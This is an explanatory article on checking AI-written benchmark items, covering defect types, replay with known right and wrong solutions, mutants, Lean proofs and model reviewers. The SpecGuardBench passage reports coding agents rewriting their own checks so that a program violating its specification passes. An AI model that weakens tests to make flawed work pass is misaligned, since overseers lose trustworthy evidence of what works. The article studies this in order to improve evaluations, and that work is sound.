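# Checking AI-generated evaluation items with little human annotation

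## What makes an evaluation item valid, and how an item fails

An evaluation, or benchmark, is a set of test items that researchers give to a language model to measure what it can do or how it behaves. Companies quote the scores when they release a model, and some use them to help decide whether it is safe to deploy. People used to write the items or collect them from exams and software projects. Language models now write many of the items, along with the answers and grading programs, faster than anyone can read them. Checking these items with little human annotation means finding out whether they are sound while experts look at only a few.

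### The parts of an item

An evaluation item includes more than its question. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines tests for AI agents, which are models that carry out a task in many steps with software tools. It lists four parts of an item: the instruction, the reference solution, the evaluation script, and the environment in which everything runs. A plain question has little or no environment, and its reference solution is just a key, the answer recorded as correct. The evaluation script is one kind of scorer, meaning anything that turns a response into a mark. A scorer can be a string match, a set of tests, a check on the state of a database, or another model acting as grader.

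The simplest case is a multiple-choice question. *Using Large Language Models for Automatic Item Generation*, by Muszyński, Plisiecki and colleagues, tests whether a model can write items for an international fourth-grade exam. For one item, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote "What is 15 + 27?" with the options 32, 42, 52 and 62. The correct answer, or key, is 42, and the scorer only has to compare the chosen option with it.

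A coding item might ask for a function that removes repeated values from a list. The model that writes the item also supplies a reference solution and some tests, such as one that checks that the input [1, 1, 2] gives [1, 2]. The model under evaluation has no access to the tests, which the scorer runs on its submitted code.

In an agent item, the instruction might be to refund a customer's order in a simulated shop. The environment holds a database of orders, the shop's policy, and tools for looking up and changing records. The reference solution is a sequence of tool calls, and the scorer compares the database after the agent's run with the one those calls would produce.

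A behavioural prompt has no single correct reply, so a grader model judges the response against a rubric instead of an answer key. For example, to test whether a model flatters people, an item might present a user who says they have stopped taking a prescribed medicine because they feel well, and who asks for congratulations.

### What validity means, and what it does not

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a repaired version of a widely used set of coding tasks, defines a task as valid if every solution that satisfies the instruction passes and every other solution fails. The same definition works for questions, with answers in place of solutions. But an item can meet this definition and still test something other than its construct, the measurement term for the ability or behaviour its author meant to test. A valid item must therefore both separate right answers from wrong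 ones and test the intended construct, and a defect is any fault that prevents either.

Validity is easy to confuse with difficulty. Another of GPT-4o's questions for fourth-graders asks how many blocks are in a box with 3 rows of 4. Expert reviewers thought it fit for second grade, but the correct answer, 12, is among the options, so the item is valid, though of little use. Mistaking an invalid item for a hard one is more serious, because a low pass rate can come from a hard problem or from a scorer that rejects good work. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, had two models flag tasks with overly strict tests in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding tasks that human experts had already screened. The thirty best submissions solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. When a model then loosened the strict tests, 61% of the 2,186 failed patches on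 those tasks passed. Some of these patches may still be wrong, since 29% of failed patches on unflagged tasks also passed when the researchers forced a loosening there, but the gap between 61% and 29% is too wide for difficulty alone to explain.

A scorer is reliable if it gives the same result on repetition. A scorer with a wrong answer key is still reliable if it gives the same wrong mark every time. Statistics such as kappa, which measure agreement between reviewers, also measure only consistency. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) make this point about their own AI auditors in *Benchmarks as Software*. An unreliable scorer does make an item invalid, however. Dan and colleagues discarded 16 tasks in which a correct patch would fail if any test in the file failed intermittently or for an unrelated reason.

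A test can be invalid even if all its items are valid. For example, a hundred valid questions on adding two-digit numbers are a poor test of mathematics because they cover only a small part of it.

### Kinds of defect

The most obvious defect is a wrong answer key, which penalizes a model for reasoning correctly. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, found a medical question whose keyed answer is that blood lactate falls during intense exercise, when it rises. They also found keys in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, that treat percentage growth as linear.

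Other items have no defensible key because the question is ambiguous or unanswerable. In one of GPT-4o's questions, 3 kilograms of apples cost 12 zlotys and 2 kilograms of pears cost 8, and the pupil must find the total price of one kilogram of each. The answer is 8 zlotys, which is not among the options. In another, about which process is essential for plant survival, all four options are correct. Making questions harder can produce the same fault. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model-written wrong options in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of an older question set, left some questions with more than one correct answer.

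Overspecified tests require details that the instruction never mentions, so some correct solutions fail. If the tests require the list-cleaning function from earlier to return [3, 1, 2] for the input [3, 1, 3, 2], a solution that returns the values in sorted order fails, although the instruction didn't specify an order. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a real task whose tests import a function named `get_annotation`. The task description never mentions that name, so many valid solutions crash on the import. An overspecified item can be fixed by changing either the test or the instruction. Dan and colleagues added the missing requirement to the instruction in 119 tasks. They discarded 22 others, including those whose tests checked how the reference solution was written, because describing that in the instruction would have given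 the solution away.

AI-written scorers seem prone to rejecting correct solutions. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) had coding agents write scorers for existing tasks and compared the verdicts with the official ones. The scorers erred mainly in this way. Strict checks can be fair, however. If a shop's policy requires the customer's confirmation before a refund and a report afterwards, a scorer may fairly check for both, provided the agent can read the policy.

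A correct response can also be marked wrong when the answer key is right but the scorer compares the response with it badly. For one GSM8K problem whose answer is 7 dollars, the scorer accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". Tu and colleagues describe a chemistry task that asks for molecules in SMILES, a text notation for chemical structures, but whose scorer looks for drug names such as Foscarnet. Such faults are easy to miss because a reviewer has to read responses as well as the item. They can also be the most common kind. Reviewers working with Truong and colleagues judged about 30 of the first 100 GSM8K items on one leaderboard to be invalid, and roughly 28 of those had grading faults.

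Tests can also be too weak and let wrong solutions pass. For example, a function that removes only neighbouring repeats turns [1, 1, 2] into [1, 2] and passes the test given earlier. In a task about a new cache, Dan and colleagues found that the tests covered only the error paths, so a cache that stored and returned nothing passed. Giveaway clues also inflate scores. In Balepur and colleagues' example, a question about recycling offers styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can, and a test-taker can pick the can as the only drink without reading the question. A model that works out the question from the options has shown some knowledge, so Balepur and colleagues report a shortcut only when models answer correctly from the options alone and guess the question wrong.

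A broken environment can make an item impossible even if the instruction and the key are good. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) give the example of an instruction to inspect a project's history with git, a version-control program, in a container where git is not installed. *WebForge* (2026), which describes a pipeline for browser tasks, mentions AI-generated websites where the solution steps refer to a button or field that is missing from the rendered page.

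The last kind of failure, measuring the wrong construct, is the hardest to detect from the marks. One prompt in AIR-Bench, a safety test, uses heavy slang to request a graphic-novel character who is a scheming "South Asian bird tech entrepreneur". It is meant to test whether a model will write a demeaning stereotype. Models that took "bird" literally and wrote about birds did better, so the item rewarded misunderstanding the slang.

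How common defects are depends on what counts as a defect. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that about 30% of the 731 public SWE-Bench Pro tasks are broken, while Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of the same tasks, or 66%. But 223 of their repairs changed only grading files, for example by narrowing a script so that it ran fewer irrelevant tests. An AI auditor built by Wang and colleagues reported major issues in 25.7% of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, ranging from 13.2% in mathematics to 42.2% in safety and alignment. Experts have confirmed only a small part of those reports. Most of the audited items also came from people or public code, so the rates may not apply to items that a model wrote from scratch.

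### How to measure a check

Any method of finding defects misses some bad items and flags some good ones. In *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory*, Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025) checked 80 AI-written multiple-choice questions by hand and found 6 defective, 3 with a wrong answer key and 3 with no correct option. A model reviewer flagged 3 of those 6, along with 2 questions they had judged sound.

| | Defective | Sound | Total |
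|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Not flagged | 3 | 72 | 75 |
| Total | 6 | 74 | 80 |

Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of defective items that the check flags, here 3 of 6, or 50%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are defective, 3 of 5, or 60%. The false-flag rate is the share of sound items that the check flags, 2 of 74, or 2.7%. Accuracy would be misleading here because the check was right about 75 of the 80 items (94%), but a check that never flagged anything would have been right about 74.

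Precision also depends on the share of items that are defective. With the same sensitivity and false-flag rate, precision would rise to 89% in a set where 30% of the items were defective and fall to 16% where only 1% were. Precision on one benchmark is therefore a poor guide to precision on another with a different defect rate. The sensitivity estimate is also uncertain because it comes from only six defective items, and detecting three of six is compatible with a true sensitivity anywhere from about 12% to 88%.

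### How defects distort scores

Let e be the defect rate, t the model's true score on the sound items, and b the rate at which its responses match the bad keys, or whatever else the faulty scorers accept. Then

observed score = (1 − e) × t + e × b

Yuan and colleagues invert the same relation to recover the true score from the observed one. Suppose models A and B have true scores of 95% and 94%, on a test where 5% of the items are defective. If both match the bad keys 10% of the time, A scores 90.75% and B scores 89.8%. Both scores are too low, but A still ranks first. If B instead matches the bad keys 40% of the time, it scores 91.3% and ranks above A.

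In general, the order of two models flips when the difference in b exceeds (1 − e)/e times the true gap between them. For models one point apart, that threshold is 19 percentage points at a defect rate of 5%, but only 3 points at 25%. Yuan and colleagues conclude that a certain share of bad items does not weaken the statistical case for a ranking, but they assume that all models match bad keys equally often, which can be false. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its researchers had judged almost impossible. On one of them, the model's reasoning drew on public release notes for a parameter that the tests needed but the task never explicitly asked for.

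The formula also shows why defective items matter more as models improve. Of the 9.25 points that model A loses in the first case, 4.5 come from defective items. For a model with a true score of 99%, defective items would account for more than four fifths of the lost points. OpenAI's audit fits this pattern. Among 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently, at least 59.4% had material flaws, although three experts had reviewed each task before release. Because OpenAI picked those tasks for their failures, the figure is not an estimate of the defect rate of the full set.

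The best-known ranking reversal caused by invalid items comes from GSM8K, a standard mathematics test until models came close to full marks. About 5% of its questions were invalid. Truong and colleagues recount that DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom before a revision dealt with these questions and second from the top afterwards. Changing so few items can move a model that far only when scores are close together, as they are near the ceiling of an old test. More recent repairs have changed scores a good deal but ranks less. When Buchanan and colleagues repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, accuracy rose by more than 10 points, but none of the 19 agents they compared moved by more than three places.

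### Why experts cannot read everything

Writing items has become cheap. In Yuan and colleagues' pipeline, a model receives a description of the ability to test and writes a question, a line of reasoning, the options and a key, checking itself at each step. It then answers its own question several times and, if its most common answer differs from the key, compares the two lines of reasoning and picks one. An item costs about half a cent and takes 0.4 minutes, so ten thousand cost around $50. Dan and colleagues, by contrast, needed 23 engineers and 404 hours, about two hours a task, to adjudicate the flags on 200 coding tasks. At that pace, ten thousand items would take one person roughly ten years of full-time work. Multiple-choice questions are faster to check, but specialised ones require experts, and careful projects use several reviewers per item. OpenAI had five engineers review every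 SWE-Bench Pro task that its first filter flagged.

Four kinds of checks need little human annotation. A team can run the item on solutions already known to be right or wrong and see how the scorer grades them. It can ask a language model to read the item and report defects. It can give the same items to many models and study the pattern of right and wrong responses. Or it can have people check a small sample.

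## Running the item: replay and known right and wrong solutions

The most direct way to check an item is to run it. In a replay, a program executes the reference solution in the item's own environment and records whether the scorer accepts it. Nobody has to read the item, because it already contains everything the run needs. The same program can also grade solutions known to be wrong, or known to be correct but different from the reference, and these reveal more about the scorer than the reference does.

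### How replay works

A replay starts by building the environment from scratch, because a file or package left over from development can hide the fact that the finished item is missing something. The program then carries out the reference solution. For the refund task described earlier, it repeats the recorded tool calls that look up the order and then refund it. The scorer grades the result as it would grade a model's, and if the solution gets less than full marks, the item is repaired or removed from the set. If the solution passes, the procedure runs again from a clean copy, because a test that depends on timing, random numbers or a network can pass once by luck.

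*WebForge*, the pipeline for AI-written browser tasks, does all this without human involvement. One agent plans a task, another builds the website, and a third improves the site by editing its source code. A validation agent then opens the site in the same Chromium browser engine the tested models will use. At each step it takes a screenshot, reads the structure of the page, works out the next action from the written solution and performs it. It also checks that the reasoning in the solution leads to the key, and compares the final result strictly with the key. A task fails if it needs more than 50 actions or the same action fails three times in a row. Of 1,260 generated tasks, 934 (74.1%) passed. In a trial on 210 tasks, removing the revision of the plan lowered the pass rate to 59.5%, and also removing the third agent lowered it to 51.4%.

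Those pass rates only approximate the share of tasks that were sound. The validation agent is a language model, so it may fail on a sound task, or work around a small error in the written solution and pass.

The rarer a scorer's chance failures are, the more times a replay must be repeated to catch them. If a scorer wrongly fails a correct solution with probability p, the chance that n runs all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Three runs have an 87.5% chance of exposing a scorer that fails half the time, but only a 27% chance of exposing one that fails a tenth of the time. Exposing the second scorer with 95% probability takes 29 runs.

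### What a pass proves

A successful replay proves that at least one path through the task satisfies this scorer in this environment. That rules out a missing program or button on that path, as well as tests so strict that they reject the item's own solution.

An item can pass replay and still be flawed. The scorer may reject every correct solution except the reference, or accept wrong ones. The key may be wrong, in which case the scorer will accept a wrong answer. Whoever wrote the reference solution may have known something that the instruction omits, so a pass does not show that someone working from the instruction alone could succeed. Replay is almost useless for a multiple-choice question, because it only compares the key with itself.

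### Adding solutions that should fail or pass

A team can learn more by giving the scorer several solutions whose correctness it already knows. A response known to be wrong is a negative control. The simplest negative control is to do nothing, and a more demanding one is a near-miss, a solution that falls just short of a correct one. The set also needs correct solutions that differ from the reference. For the refund task it might look like this:

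| Solution | Required mark | Meaning of the opposite mark |
|---|---|---|
| Make the reference tool calls | Pass | The environment, scorer or reference is broken |
| Do nothing | Fail | The scorer rewards inaction |
| Refund the order next to the right one | Fail | The test is weak |
| Look up the order twice, then refund it | Pass | The test is overspecified |

A program can derive all of these from the reference by dropping a step, shifting a value or adding a harmless lookup. The idea also applies to plain questions, where submitting "$7.00" as well as "$7" would have exposed the faulty GSM8K scorer described earlier.

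Zhang and colleagues turned this into a formal procedure. They wanted to compare AI-written scorers with official ones, so they first had to find out which official verdicts they could trust. They set five conditions, or gates:

1. The official scorer accepts the reference solution.
2. It accepts some solutions in the set and rejects others, so it does not simply give everything the same mark.
3. When the researchers delete one check from the scorer, at least one solution exposes the deletion. If none does, the set of solutions is too weak to test that check.
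4. A person examines every solution that receives an unexpected mark and decides whether the solution or the scorer is at fault.
5. Three runs give the same marks.

The gates exposed the clearest problems in tau2-bench, which tests customer-service agents. The researchers built solutions for 146 airline and banking tasks. The scorer marked every solution correctly on 89 tasks. On another 33, it rejected inaction but accepted at least one near-miss, catching an average of 53% of each task's near-misses. The remaining 24 were airline tasks whose reference solution leaves the database unchanged. This can be correct, because policy may require the agent to refuse a request. But an agent that does nothing also leaves the database unchanged, and on 23 of these tasks the score depended only on the database, so inaction earned full marks. The scorer never rejected a correct variant of a reference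 solution, so replay alone would have revealed none of these problems.

A failed replay is harder to interpret. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks, the reference solution failed its own tests on 22 of 66 tasks in Zhang and colleagues' setup. Ten more tasks produced no pass or fail result, and one environment did not build. They excluded these 33 tasks, half the benchmark, but did not count them as defective because the fault could lie in their own setup. A team that builds its own tasks is better placed to find the cause than an outside auditor, who may have to exclude many tasks.

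In the other 33 tasks, some damaged solutions were still correct. The researchers cut reference scripts short or corrupted their output, for example by multiplying a number by 1.1 or removing the last tenth of a file. The official tests accepted 44 of the 133 damaged solutions. On inspection, 34 of those 44 still met every requirement of the task. Some cuts had removed only a line that printed a message. The other ten, spread over six tasks, broke a requirement that the tests did not check. Without the inspection, the researchers would have reported 44 test failures instead of ten.

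The same caution applies to Zhang and colleagues' result for DeepSWE, a set of coding tasks with hand-written tests. They removed one block of changes at a time from each task's reference solution, and on 36 of 106 tasks at least one of the resulting patches still got full marks. They regard such a patch as incomplete by construction, but the instruction may not always have asked for the missing block. When they removed single lines instead, a shortened patch got full marks on 50 tasks, though on at least 18 of them the missing line was only a comment or documentation.

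An AI auditor can also read a scorer's code and design near-misses that target its weaknesses. On 82 tasks from the benchmark Agents' Last Exam, such an auditor reported 723 suspected faults, of which 158 survived a second model's attempt to refute them. The researchers then tried to run counterexamples for 70 of those. They confirmed 36 faults, across 27 tasks, refuted 2 and could not run 1. The other 31 were inconclusive because the reference solution did not get full marks. One scorer compared only five totals, so it gave full marks to a program that had assigned every transaction to "unknown customer".

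Known solutions are just as useful when the scorer is a model. MCP-Atlas, a test of tool use, has a single model judge that compares each answer with a list of facts and should accept numbers up to 5% off. Across 500 tasks, the judge gave different verdicts on 72 when it graded the same input twice, and it rejected a correct paraphrase of the reference on 47. It also rejected numbers that were 4% off on 100 tasks and accepted numbers that were 6% off on 40.

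### Mutants

Software testers produce near-misses systematically by making mutants, which are copies of a correct program with one deliberate fault each. La, Jo and colleagues (2026) used mutants to check the hidden tests of 110 coding tasks in *GameEngineBench*. To make the tasks, they removed working features from nine existing video-game projects, and the model under test has to write those features again. People wrote the original games, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 helped write the tests.

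The researchers began with the basic controls. All 220 runs of the reference solutions passed, and the projects with a feature removed failed because of the missing behaviour. The reason for failure matters because a test that crashes on everything would also fail these projects.

La and colleagues then made 567 mutants for 72 of the tasks. A model drafted the faults, and a review removed any that did not break the program. Some mutants contained a wrong calculation. Others declared a function without implementing it, or failed to send a value from the game's server to the players. The tests rejected 550 of the mutants, or 97.0%. La and colleagues call this an upper bound because they had used the same mutants to find and repair weak tests. A fair estimate of the rejection rate for new faults would require mutants that had not been used this way.

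Mutants also show which tests are needed to catch certain faults. The tests rejected 65 of 67 mutants with faults in the exchange between server and players. Of those 65, 51 failed only the tests that checked a connected player's copy of the game, so a simpler suite without those tests would have missed them.

Agents' own mistakes can differ from planted ones, so the researchers also examined 1,210 submissions from AI agents. Of the 493 that passed every test that didn't run a full game session, 209 (42%) failed a test that did. Every mutant is wrong, so mutants can't be used to check whether the tests reject correct work. To check this, two experts reviewed 195 of the submissions and upheld every verdict.

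### Proving that no solution can pass

Running solutions can show that an item is possible, but no number of failures shows that it is impossible. A proof can show this if the requirements are precise enough. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark in which agents write programs and prove that they meet their specifications. The programs and proofs are written in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. Language models translated or drafted the specifications from existing software, and people reviewed each stage.

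The benchmark also accepts proofs that an item is defective. Write S(x) for "program x satisfies specification S". An agent can then report a defect by proving one of three statements:

- The reference program r violates at least one specification: S(r) is false for some S.
- A specification is impossible: there is no x for which S(x) is true.
- A group of specifications conflict: each is satisfiable alone, but no single x satisfies them all.

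One conflict concerned Base64, a way of writing data as text that uses the equals sign as padding. One specification required the program to recognise the equals sign. Another required it to reject every character between "9" and "A" in the standard character order, a range that includes the equals sign, so no program could satisfy both. Manual review had missed the error, but an agent proved the conflict in one line after writing out the two definitions.

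This procedure revealed 38 defective specifications in 9 of the 43 software projects. Sixteen were in one project, so they may share a cause. Many of the others lacked a condition. Three, for example, made a claim about pairs of bit sequences that holds only if the first is no longer than the second. The repairs needed checking too. A second AI auditor found that the researchers' first correction to four other specifications was unsound.

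These proofs show that a specification is impossible to meet or that a reference program violates it, but not that an achievable specification expresses what its author wanted. One project asks for the cheapest way to assign workers to jobs, and its reference program uses an efficient algorithm. Three agents replaced that algorithm with one that tries every possible assignment. Ye and colleagues accept the resulting program as correct because the specifications set no speed requirement, although it would be far too slow for practical use. The method also needs requirements in formal logic, which few evaluation items have.

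### Why a failed solution needs a judge

A single wrong solution that passes proves that a test is weak, and a program can generate hundreds of wrong solutions. A solution that fails shows that a test is overspecified only if the solution was correct, and someone has to judge that. Programs can generate some correct variants, but these stay close to the reference solution. An overspecified test typically rejects solutions that take a different approach, and judging those usually takes an expert.

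Zhang and colleagues ran all five gates on 140 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the set of coding tasks that experts had already screened. Of these, 138 passed, and the other two gave different verdicts on repeated runs. The researchers tried only the reference solution, an empty patch and, on most tasks, the reference with one line missing. None was a correct alternative to the reference, so the gates could not reveal an overspecified test.

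OpenAI looked for that fault in the audit described earlier, in which at least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks. They judged 59.4% of the tasks flawed: 35.5% had tests that enforced implementation details, 18.8% had tests that checked for functions the description never mentioned, and 5.1% had other problems.

One of these tasks came from a code change that fixed three separate faults in a mathematical function. The task description covers only one of them, but the tests check all three, so models often made the fix they were asked for but still failed. The reference solution contains all three fixes and passes, so neither replaying it nor running broken patches could have revealed the problem.

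OpenAI used models' failed attempts as part of the evidence when it checked SWE-Bench Pro for broken tasks. An automated filter examined the instructions, tests and attempts for 731 tasks and flagged 286. AI investigators then ran tests and studied the failures inside each flagged task's own code, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five engineers separately reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

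The engineers' part of that audit took 1,430 individual reviews, which is a lot of annotation. Neither group examined the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true defect rate could be higher. Some tests were too strict, and others checked too little. The engineers named checking too little as the main problem on 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the AI-assisted review did so on 4.1%.

Both OpenAI audits concern tasks made from human-written code and issue reports. OpenAI attributes much of the tests' strictness to this origin, because developers write tests to confirm one particular change, and those tests may reject other ways of doing the same job. Most of the benchmarks Zhang and colleagues examined are also largely human-made. AI-written tasks can have the same faults, and they add another that replay is poorly suited to finding.

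### When the task, solution and tests share a mistake

Suppose a shop allows refunds within 30 days of purchase, but the model writing the refund task counts the 30 days from delivery. It picks an order that the customer bought 35 days ago and received 25 days ago. Its reference solution refunds the order, and its scorer expects the refund. Replaying the reference solution passes, and the other controls also give the expected results: doing nothing fails, refunding a neighbouring order fails, and adding an extra lookup passes. Yet an agent that applies the policy correctly will refuse the refund and get no marks. The controls don't catch the mistake because they are all derived from the same reference solution.

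*SpecGuardBench* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this kind of mistake spreads from a solution to its tests. The researchers gave four coding agents a written specification and a program, and asked them to write checks, treating the specification as the standard. They then ran the checks on correct programs and on one that violated the specification. When the agents had seen a correct program, their checks classified every program correctly on 45% to 63% of 291 tasks.

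On 100 of the tasks, the researchers repeated the experiment but showed the agents the program that violated the specification. The share of tasks with fully correct checks fell by 19 to 31 percentage points, including a fall from 52% to 21% for Claude Opus 5. When Claude Opus 5's checks rejected the program it had seen, it usually concluded that the checks were wrong, and it often ended up with checks that accepted the violation. GPT-5.6-sol usually concluded that the program was wrong, but its checks then tended to include requirements that were not in the specification. Depending on the agent, the checks rejected the correct program on 12% to 41% of the tasks.

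The programs came from human-written software, and a model added the violations. Zhong and colleagues kept only violations that the software's original tests missed, so the effect may be smaller for more obvious mistakes. Still, the experiment gives a good reason to hide the reference solution from whoever writes the tests.

*CLI-Universe* (2026), a pipeline for AI-written command-line tasks, follows that rule. One agent writes the tests and another writes the solution, and neither has access to the other's work. The tests must fail on the initial environment and pass after the solution has run. If only one agent misreads the task, the solution will usually fail the tests and the pipeline will discard the task. This makes replay much more informative than when one agent writes both parts.

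Scorers and solutions written independently often disagree. Zhang and colleagues had agents write scorers for 33 Terminal-Bench tasks without seeing the reference solutions. Counting a missing verdict as a rejection, the scorers accepted the reference solution on only 30% to 52% of the tasks, depending on the software that ran the agents. On an earlier version of the benchmark, tests written with the method in *CLI-Universe* accepted the official solution on 91% of the sampled tasks. The two figures come from different tasks and procedures, but in both cases replay would expose tests that reject a known solution.

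Separating the two agents in *CLI-Universe* has limits, because they work from the same plan and can both inherit an error in it. Another of the pipeline's filters could even favour defective tasks. To remove easy tasks, it keeps a task only if an agent fails without a private hint and succeeds with it. Hard tasks meet this condition, but so do tasks whose instructions leave out something that only the hint supplies. Only 33.6% of the candidate tasks pass the whole pipeline, but this figure doesn't measure how many were defective, because some filters remove tasks for being easy or unoriginal.

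Another approach is to calculate the answer key instead of letting a model state it. In *AutoGym* (Noronha, Ravikumar and Lin, 2026), a model writes a plan for how to derive the answer and what the scorer should check. The pipeline then builds the environment and runs the derivation on the data in it. Of two batches of 350 candidate tasks each, 297 and 280 remained after repairs. In one task, a purchasing manager asks whether "our APAC vendors" (suppliers in the Asia-Pacific region) are "hitting the mark this quarter". The program calculates that 78 of 96 deliveries arrived on time, or 81.25%, below the required 90%.

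This protects the key against arithmetic errors and mismatches with the data, but the derivation can still rest on a doubtful reading of the question. The 96 deliveries include only those from metals suppliers, because the plan is based on reading the manager's phrase "our APAC vendors" that way, although there is no mention of metals in the question. An agent that counted all suppliers in the region could get a different percentage and fail. Noronha and colleagues include a validation step that looks for other equally defensible answers, but running the reference solution cannot show whether the plan's reading is fair. To judge that, a person or a model has to read the question and the environment to see what the agent could learn from them about the manager's job.

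## What a model reviewer finds by reading an item

A language model can do this kind of reading for a few cents an item. A team gives the model some or all of the item's parts and a description of what to look for, and the model returns a list of possible defects. A model reviewer doesn't need a working environment or an alternative solution to try, so it can look for the overspecified tests that replay misses. Its accuracy depends heavily on what the team shows it and asks it to return.

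### What the reviewer sees

A reviewer that sees only the question can notice ambiguous wording, but to check the answer key it has to solve the problem itself, which small models often can't do. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026), two small models graded answers to questions about a type of solar cell. The larger model gave the right verdict 88% of the time when it was shown the correct answer, but neither model could reliably tell right answers from wrong ones without it.

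A reviewer that sees the key may accept it without checking. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had models mark answers to 1,151 school and university physics questions, in some runs with a deliberately false solution as a guide. The false solutions made the marks less accurate, although the models still ranked the answers much as human markers did. A reviewer that relies on a wrong key in this way will miss the defect it is meant to find. It is safer to have the model answer the question before it sees the key.

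A reference solution could anchor a reviewer in the same way, which is one reason Aggarwal and Hu withhold it from the models that look for overspecified tests. When they added the solution to the prompt on 138 tasks with known labels, five verdicts changed. Rerunning the original prompt changed six, so any anchoring was too small to detect.

The reviewer can find other defects only by comparing the task with its reference solution. In one task from ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks for agents, the instructions name `ecg_1000hz.csv` as the file to analyse, but the reference solution reads `bio_eventrelated_100hz.csv`.

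Sample responses can expose faults in the scorer. Tu and colleagues tested this with BenchGuard, their tool for auditing agent tasks. On ScienceAgentBench, adding programs that agents had written helped four of five models find more of the known defects. On a biology benchmark, they added only short summaries of the agents' work, and the results were mixed. One model improved from matching 46% of the known defects to matching 67%, while another fell from 54% to 33%.

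### What the reviewer returns

BenchGuard's prompt requires the model to give the file and line behind each finding, its severity, a suggested repair, and a confidence between 0 and 1, so that a person doesn't have to work out why an item was called defective. The model must merge two findings if one repair would fix both, and split a finding if half of it could be fixed alone. It must also ignore missing details that an agent could look up while working, such as column names, but report missing choices that the agent couldn't look up, such as a statistical threshold. BenchGuard drops findings with a confidence below 0.3, but Tu and colleagues warn that the confidence numbers are not calibrated, so findings rated 0.8 aren't necessarily right 80% of the time.

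### Looking for one kind of defect

Aggarwal and Hu's study is the most careful measurement of a model reviewer so far, but it covers only overspecified tests. The reviewer sees the task description and the tests, and judges whether every correct fix that a competent developer might reasonably write would pass. It has to assume that the developer knows the project and has read the description, but has not seen the tests or the original fix.

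The prompt breaks this question into steps. The model lists everything the tests require and decides whether the description or an existing convention settles each requirement. For each requirement that remains open, it describes a correct fix that would fail, or explains why there is none. It then gives a score from 1 to 4, using examples like these:

| Score | What the tests check | Example |
|---|---|---|
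| 1 | What the description says | Clearing a queue leaves items behind; the test clears it and checks that it is empty |
| 2 | Also what a careful reader would infer | 2.5 rounds to 2 instead of 3; the test also tries −2.5 |
| 3 | One valid choice among several | An unknown format should give a clear error; the test requires one exact message |
| 4 | How the author wrote the fix | Saving a name with an emoji crashes; the test calls a private function and expects "?" |

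An item that scores 3 or 4 counts as overspecified. In one item from SWE-bench Verified, a form for choosing dates crashed when someone submitted a very large year. The tests require the fixed form to return exactly "0-0-0", which the description never mentions. A fix that returns the submitted values also stops the crash but fails the tests.

Aggarwal and Hu used two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and flagged a task only if both gave it at least a 3. They tuned the prompt on the 138 tasks mentioned earlier and tested it once on 206 others. Human audits had already identified 112 of the 206 as overspecified. The other 94 counted as sound because three annotators had found no problem with the tests and at least 90% of the top submissions had passed them using different patches.

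| Reviewer | Sensitivity | False-flag rate |
|---|---|---|
| Both models must flag | 89% (100 of 112) | 4% (4 of 94) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 alone | 89% (100 of 112) | 4% (4 of 94) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol alone | 94% (105 of 112) | 18% (17 of 94) |

Claude Opus 5.5 alone did as well as the pair. The counts were identical, so GPT-6.1 Sol must have flagged every task that Claude did, and requiring both models to agree changed nothing. Using a second model still helps a team that doesn't know in advance which model wrongly flags fewer sound tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol alone wrongly flagged more than a sixth of them.

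Even in the four false flags, the reviewer identified real choices that the task description left open, such as an exact error message. Nearly all the top submissions happened to choose what the tests required. These tasks may well be defective under the strict definition of validity, though the defect does little harm.

The 206 tasks were clear cases, so error rates are probably higher on borderline ones. When the two models reviewed all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, their agreement (kappa) fell to 0.61, from 0.82 on the test tasks. Sensitivity was 97% on tasks that OpenAI had left out of SWE-bench Verified, but 78% on tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, whose longer descriptions specify more of what the tests check.

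The pair flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified and 35% of the public SWE-Bench Pro tasks, at about 7 cents a task. If the 4% false-flag rate held throughout SWE-bench Verified, at most about 20 of the 117 flags there would be false. The false-flag rate on SWE-Bench Pro is unknown because Aggarwal and Hu had no tasks from it that they could safely call sound. OpenAI's estimate that about 30% of those tasks are broken is similar to the 35% flagged, but it covers every kind of defect.

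### Testing the flags by running code

If a flagged test is too strict, loosening it should let some failed patches pass. Aggarwal and Hu tested this in the regrading described in the first section, where 61% of 2,186 failed patches passed looser tests. The patches came from the thirty best submissions and had failed only the flagged tests. Claude Opus 5.5 rewrote those tests, and Aggarwal and Hu kept a rewrite only if it still rejected the unrepaired code and accepted both the reference solution and the patches that had passed before.

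In one task, the description says a program should follow a standard that puts its data in one folder, but the original tests require another. All thirty submissions had failed, and all thirty passed once the test was loosened. Such repairs can also make a test too permissive, and this one would accept a temporary folder that nothing in the description supports.

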